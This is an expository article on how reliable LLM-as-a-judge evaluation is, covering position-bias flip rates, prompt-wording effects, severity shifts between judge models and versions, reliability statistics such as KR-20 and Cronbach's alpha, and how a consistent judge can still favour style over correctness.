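*Reliability without Validity* reports that the median flip rate of 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in its favored position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so its biased choices were consistent from run to run.

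A judge can have a low position bias and still change its verdict often when the answers are swapped, if some changes favor the first answer and others the second. When KC's small Qwen judge compared original answers with damaged ones, swapping the order changed its verdict on 37 of 100 English pairs. About 22 of those changes favored the first answer and 15 the second, so the original won only 7 percentage points more often when it came first.

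The same data show the value of running both orders. A flipped pair always contains one right and one wrong verdict. If the judge never called a tie, the 37 flips account for all 37 of its mistakes in 200 English verdicts. It never preferred the damaged answer in both orders, so counting flipped pairs as ties would have removed all of its wrong choices.

Yorke's plain reruns showed that some flips are not caused by order. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark also reports how often verdicts change in a plain rerun.

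### Prompt wording

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, adapted a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of responses. Here each answer takes the place of a student, and each wording of the judge's prompt takes the place of an exam question. The researchers used the original prompt and three small variations, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Their model is

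probability that the score is at least k = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (quality − threshold for k)))

Each answer has one quality value across all four wordings, while each wording has its own discrimination and thresholds. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the discrimination is 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. The answer then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If a typo in the prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%.

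Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the fitted model. Prompt consistency is how much the spread of quality within each score level varies between wordings, and they accept values up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is

marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality ÷ (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty of the estimates)

and they accept values above 0.7. On the correctness criterion of HelpSteer2, only Gemini 2.5 Flash met both standards. The table compares marginal reliability for correctness and verbosity on the same dataset.

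| Judge | Correctness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.54 | 0.83 |

No judge was more reliable on correctness than on verbosity, a difference that can inflate the estimated weight of verbosity. But the difference may come as much from the dataset as from the judges, since marginal reliability also rises when the answers differ more. If HelpSteer2's answers vary widely in length and less in correctness, a judge equally careful about both would still get a higher figure for verbosity. Low marginal reliability, which Choi and colleagues take as evidence of "fundamental model limitations", may therefore result from the choice of answers.

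The estimated quality also comes entirely from the judge's own scores. If a judge gives polished answers high correctness scores under all four wordings, polish will raise the estimated quality and the judge will still appear reliable. Choi and colleagues therefore also compare judges with people, partly by measuring the distance between the two distributions of estimated quality. If the distributions matched, that distance would be zero even if the answers the judge rated highest were the ones people rated lowest. Their correlations between judge and human scores on individual answers are more informative, and were only 0.2 to 0.5 on text.

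On three criteria for conversations, replacing a 3-point scale with a 5-point scale raised marginal reliability from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95. A 7-point scale gave no consistent further gain.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) changed other details of the prompt: the order in which the rubric describes the score levels, the labels of the levels (numbers, letters or Roman numerals), and the score attached to a reference answer. Changing the order or labels moved GPT-4o's correlation with gold scores by at most about 0.03. Qwen3-8B was more sensitive; on one benchmark, its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the levels appeared in random order.

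The reference answer had the largest effect. When the prompt included a reference with a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the tested answer a similar score. A reference with full marks distorted scores less and gave the best accuracy. However, the researchers measured accuracy by correlation, which stays the same if every score rises by one point. Counting how many scores changed would measure the effect on individual answers more directly.

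### Judge model and version

Correlations also don't show how much judges differ in severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, the twelve judges' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. But on a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points higher than people did on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. On the English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and the harshest judge was 15% to 33%. A large gap is more likely among eleven judges than between two raters, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was also 8 to 15 times that of the two raters.

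The intraclass correlation takes severity into account. In its simplest form for absolute scores, it is

intraclass correlation = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)

A second version leaves out the variance between judges, so it measures only whether judges put the answers in a similar order. With the variances from Sunkavalli's audit, the first version is about 0.60 and the second is about 0.72.

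Generalizability theory splits the variance further, so a researcher can predict what would happen with more judges or more repeats. In the audit, about 60% of the variance came from the essays and their prompts. About 32% came from the judges, roughly half of it from general severity and half from particular judges' reactions to particular essays or prompts. Repeats accounted for the remaining 8%. The dependability of an average score is

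dependability = 60 ÷ (60 + 32 ÷ number of judges + 8 ÷ (number of judges × repeats per judge))

One call to one judge gives a reliability of 0.60. Three calls to the same judge raise it only to 0.63, and no number of repeats can raise it above 0.65, while one call to each of three judges gives 0.82. A reliable panel can still be wrong, since eleven of the twelve judges were harsher than the human scorers.

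Replacing a judge with a newer version can change its severity too:

| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. Agreement with human scores also changed clearly in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected such shifts to leave it unchanged. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect the four larger shifts in severity, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

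Human scores on a sample of essays can correct a judge's average severity but not its other disagreements with people. Subtracting the average difference between judge and human scores on 100 essays lowered the judges' typical error from 191 to 160 points. The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. At a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. After it, Nova Lite wrongly failed 10% but also wrongly passed 16%.

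### Language and task domain

A judge that is reliable in one language or subject may not be in another. KC's Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 67% of Hindi pairs, 64% of Arabic pairs and 63% of English pairs, but only 48% of Swahili pairs. If there were no ties, it was right in both orders on 40 of the 100 Swahili pairs and wrong in both on only 8, which is somewhat better than KC's description of the Swahili verdicts as effectively random. The original answers were few and differed between languages, so the comparison suggests that reliability may vary by language but doesn't measure by how much. A better test would use translations of the same answers with the same errors.

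Results about the effects of prompt wording in one language may not carry over to another. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity on the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but not on the English ones (0.56). The essays and rubrics also differed between the two languages, so language itself may not be the cause.

Reliability can also depend on the task. In *MÖVE*, three judges' scores for factual correctness had an alpha of 0.68 on question answering and 0.55 on summaries. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and human experts in ten studies, which is high but comes from varied tasks. An average can also hide low agreement on a single criterion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), judges used seven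 criteria to check replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Overall kappa with human consensus was between 0.56 and 0.75 for three judges, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

### Reliability from a single set of scores

Some statistics seem to avoid the need for reruns or gold labels. KR-20, which psychologists developed for tests with right and wrong answers, needs only one set of yes/no verdicts:

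KR-20 = (K ÷ (K − 1)) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the total scores)

K is the number of checklist items, and p is the share of answers that pass a given item. The value is high when answers that pass one item tend to pass the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether the value provides any information about the judge.

One study used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a ten-item checklist. Each answer was written to contain a chosen set of items, so the gold verdicts had no errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and gave 180 usable replies. The reliability coefficient KR-20 was 0.5223 on Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts. A perfect judge would also have scored 0.52, so the mediocre value should not be blamed on Claude.

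With only one judge and one prompt, we can't tell how much the judge affects the scores because we have nothing to compare them with. If the judge is too generous to one answer on several items, that answer looks better. If it misreads one item in many answers, that item looks easier. Its other mistakes look like ordinary variation between items. Separating the judge's influence requires gold labels, a second judge, or a second wording of the prompt.

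The choice of answers has a large effect on KR-20. In Zhu's simulations, a judge that erred on 4.72% of verdicts, as Claude did, had a KR-20 of 0.01 when all answers were about equally good and 0.68 when they varied widely in quality. Zhu acknowledges that the close match between Claude's KR-20 and the gold value was partly luck. Random errors at Claude's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Claude's errors clustered in particular answers, which raised it again.

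The error rates show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Claude accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all of its 85 mistakes were giving credit that the answers hadn't earned. For example, it credited an answer about refrigerators with a point about an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Five checklist items caused 25 of the mistakes, so the developer can start by rewriting those. Zhu's answers often repeat the checklist's wording, so error rates on ordinary answers would probably be higher.

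Cronbach's alpha, a generalisation of KR-20 to graded scores, has the same limitation. Feuer and colleagues used it in their 2025 study of Arena-Hard-Auto as part of their index of psychometric validity. For each criterion, they treated the benchmark's questions as the items:

Cronbach's alpha = (n ÷ (n − 1)) × (1 − sum of the variances for single questions ÷ variance of the total)

Here n is the number of questions. With 500 questions, alpha is high even if scores on different questions are barely related. An average correlation of 0.02 gives an alpha of about 0.91. Alpha also rises when the competing models differ more in quality, and one of the study's sets of models ranged from OPT-125m to GPT-4. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that a judge applied a criterion well. Arena-Hard-Auto has no gold verdicts, so nobody can calculate what a perfect judge would have scored.

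Part of this criticism doesn't apply to comparisons between judges. As Zhu points out, if two judges score the same answers to the same questions, a difference in alpha can't come from the benchmark. It reflects how consistently each judge separated the models. It doesn't show which judge was more accurate, because a judge that favored one model's tone would raise alpha by scoring that model highly on every question. The comparison is also invalid if the judges scored different sets of models. The study's finding that the five criteria explain only part of the variation in verdicts doesn't depend on alpha.

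### Why a consistent judge can still overweight style

A judge can get a perfect result on every test of reliability without ever considering correctness. For example, a judge that always picks the better-written answer would give the same verdict on every run, whichever order the answers appear in and however the prompt is worded. If it could recognise good writing in several languages and subjects, it would be consistent across those too.

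Agreement with gold labels may also fail to reveal that a judge favors style over correctness. Suppose a judge always picks the better-written answer, which is also the more correct one in 80 of 100 pairs. It agrees with the gold labels 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60 if the correct answer appears equally often in each position. But it is wrong on all 20 pairs where style and correctness conflict. Only separate results for those pairs, or a test of sensitivity to factual errors, would show this.

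Reliability statistics separate stable variation from random variation, and a steady preference for style counts as stable. The fitted weights in *JudgeProfile* were very stable within each judge, which shows that the judges have consistent priorities but not that those priorities are right. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a style bias if they all learned to favor the same kind of writing.

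Low reliability limits validity. In classical test theory, a score with a reliability of 0.60 can't correlate above √0.60, or 0.77, with the quality it is supposed to measure. High reliability raises that limit but doesn't ensure that the score measures the right quality. For example, Qwen 3 8B's judgments were almost perfectly repeatable on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.289 on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness.

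### What a benchmark should report

*Reliability without Validity* proposes that the minimum test before using a judge should include reporting kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, swapping the order of the answers, running the judge at least three times at temperature zero, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. This is a sensible start, but three runs at temperature zero will show little about a judge that normally runs at a higher temperature. They also don't measure the effect of prompt wording, for which Zhu recommends a separate study with more than three versions of the instructions.

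Zhu adds that any reliability coefficient should appear next to its value on gold verdicts, along with the number of answers and questions and the spread of the gold scores. The full table of judge verdicts against gold labels is also worth publishing, because readers can calculate agreement, kappa and both error rates from it. For a judge that runs on a company's servers, the report should give the exact model version and its results on a fixed set of answers, so others can check whether the judge has changed.

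For a judge of correctness, the most useful addition would be separate error rates for well-written and badly written answers. The figures here are invented, with 100 answers in each row:

| Answer | Judge's mistake | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and well written | rejects it | 1% |
| Correct with stylistic errors | rejects it | 18% |
| Factual error, with stylistic errors | accepts it | 12% |
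| Factual error, well written | accepts it | 35% |

The overall error rate is 16.5%, which doesn't measure the effect of style. The separate rates show that good writing almost triples the chance that the judge accepts a false claim, and that nearly all the correct answers it rejects are badly written. If the judge is supposed to assess overall quality, rejecting a badly written answer may not be a mistake. The benchmark should then report how often the judge prefers a correct answer to a better-written false one, with separate figures for serious and trivial errors.

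These rates are meaningful only when measured on enough wrong answers. In the earlier example, the judge passed 9 of 10 wrong answers, which gives a 95% interval for its false-accept rate of about 60% to 98%. With 100 wrong answers, the interval for a rate of 35% is about 26% to 45%. If several answers respond to the same question, the judge's errors on them may be related, which would make the true uncertainty larger.
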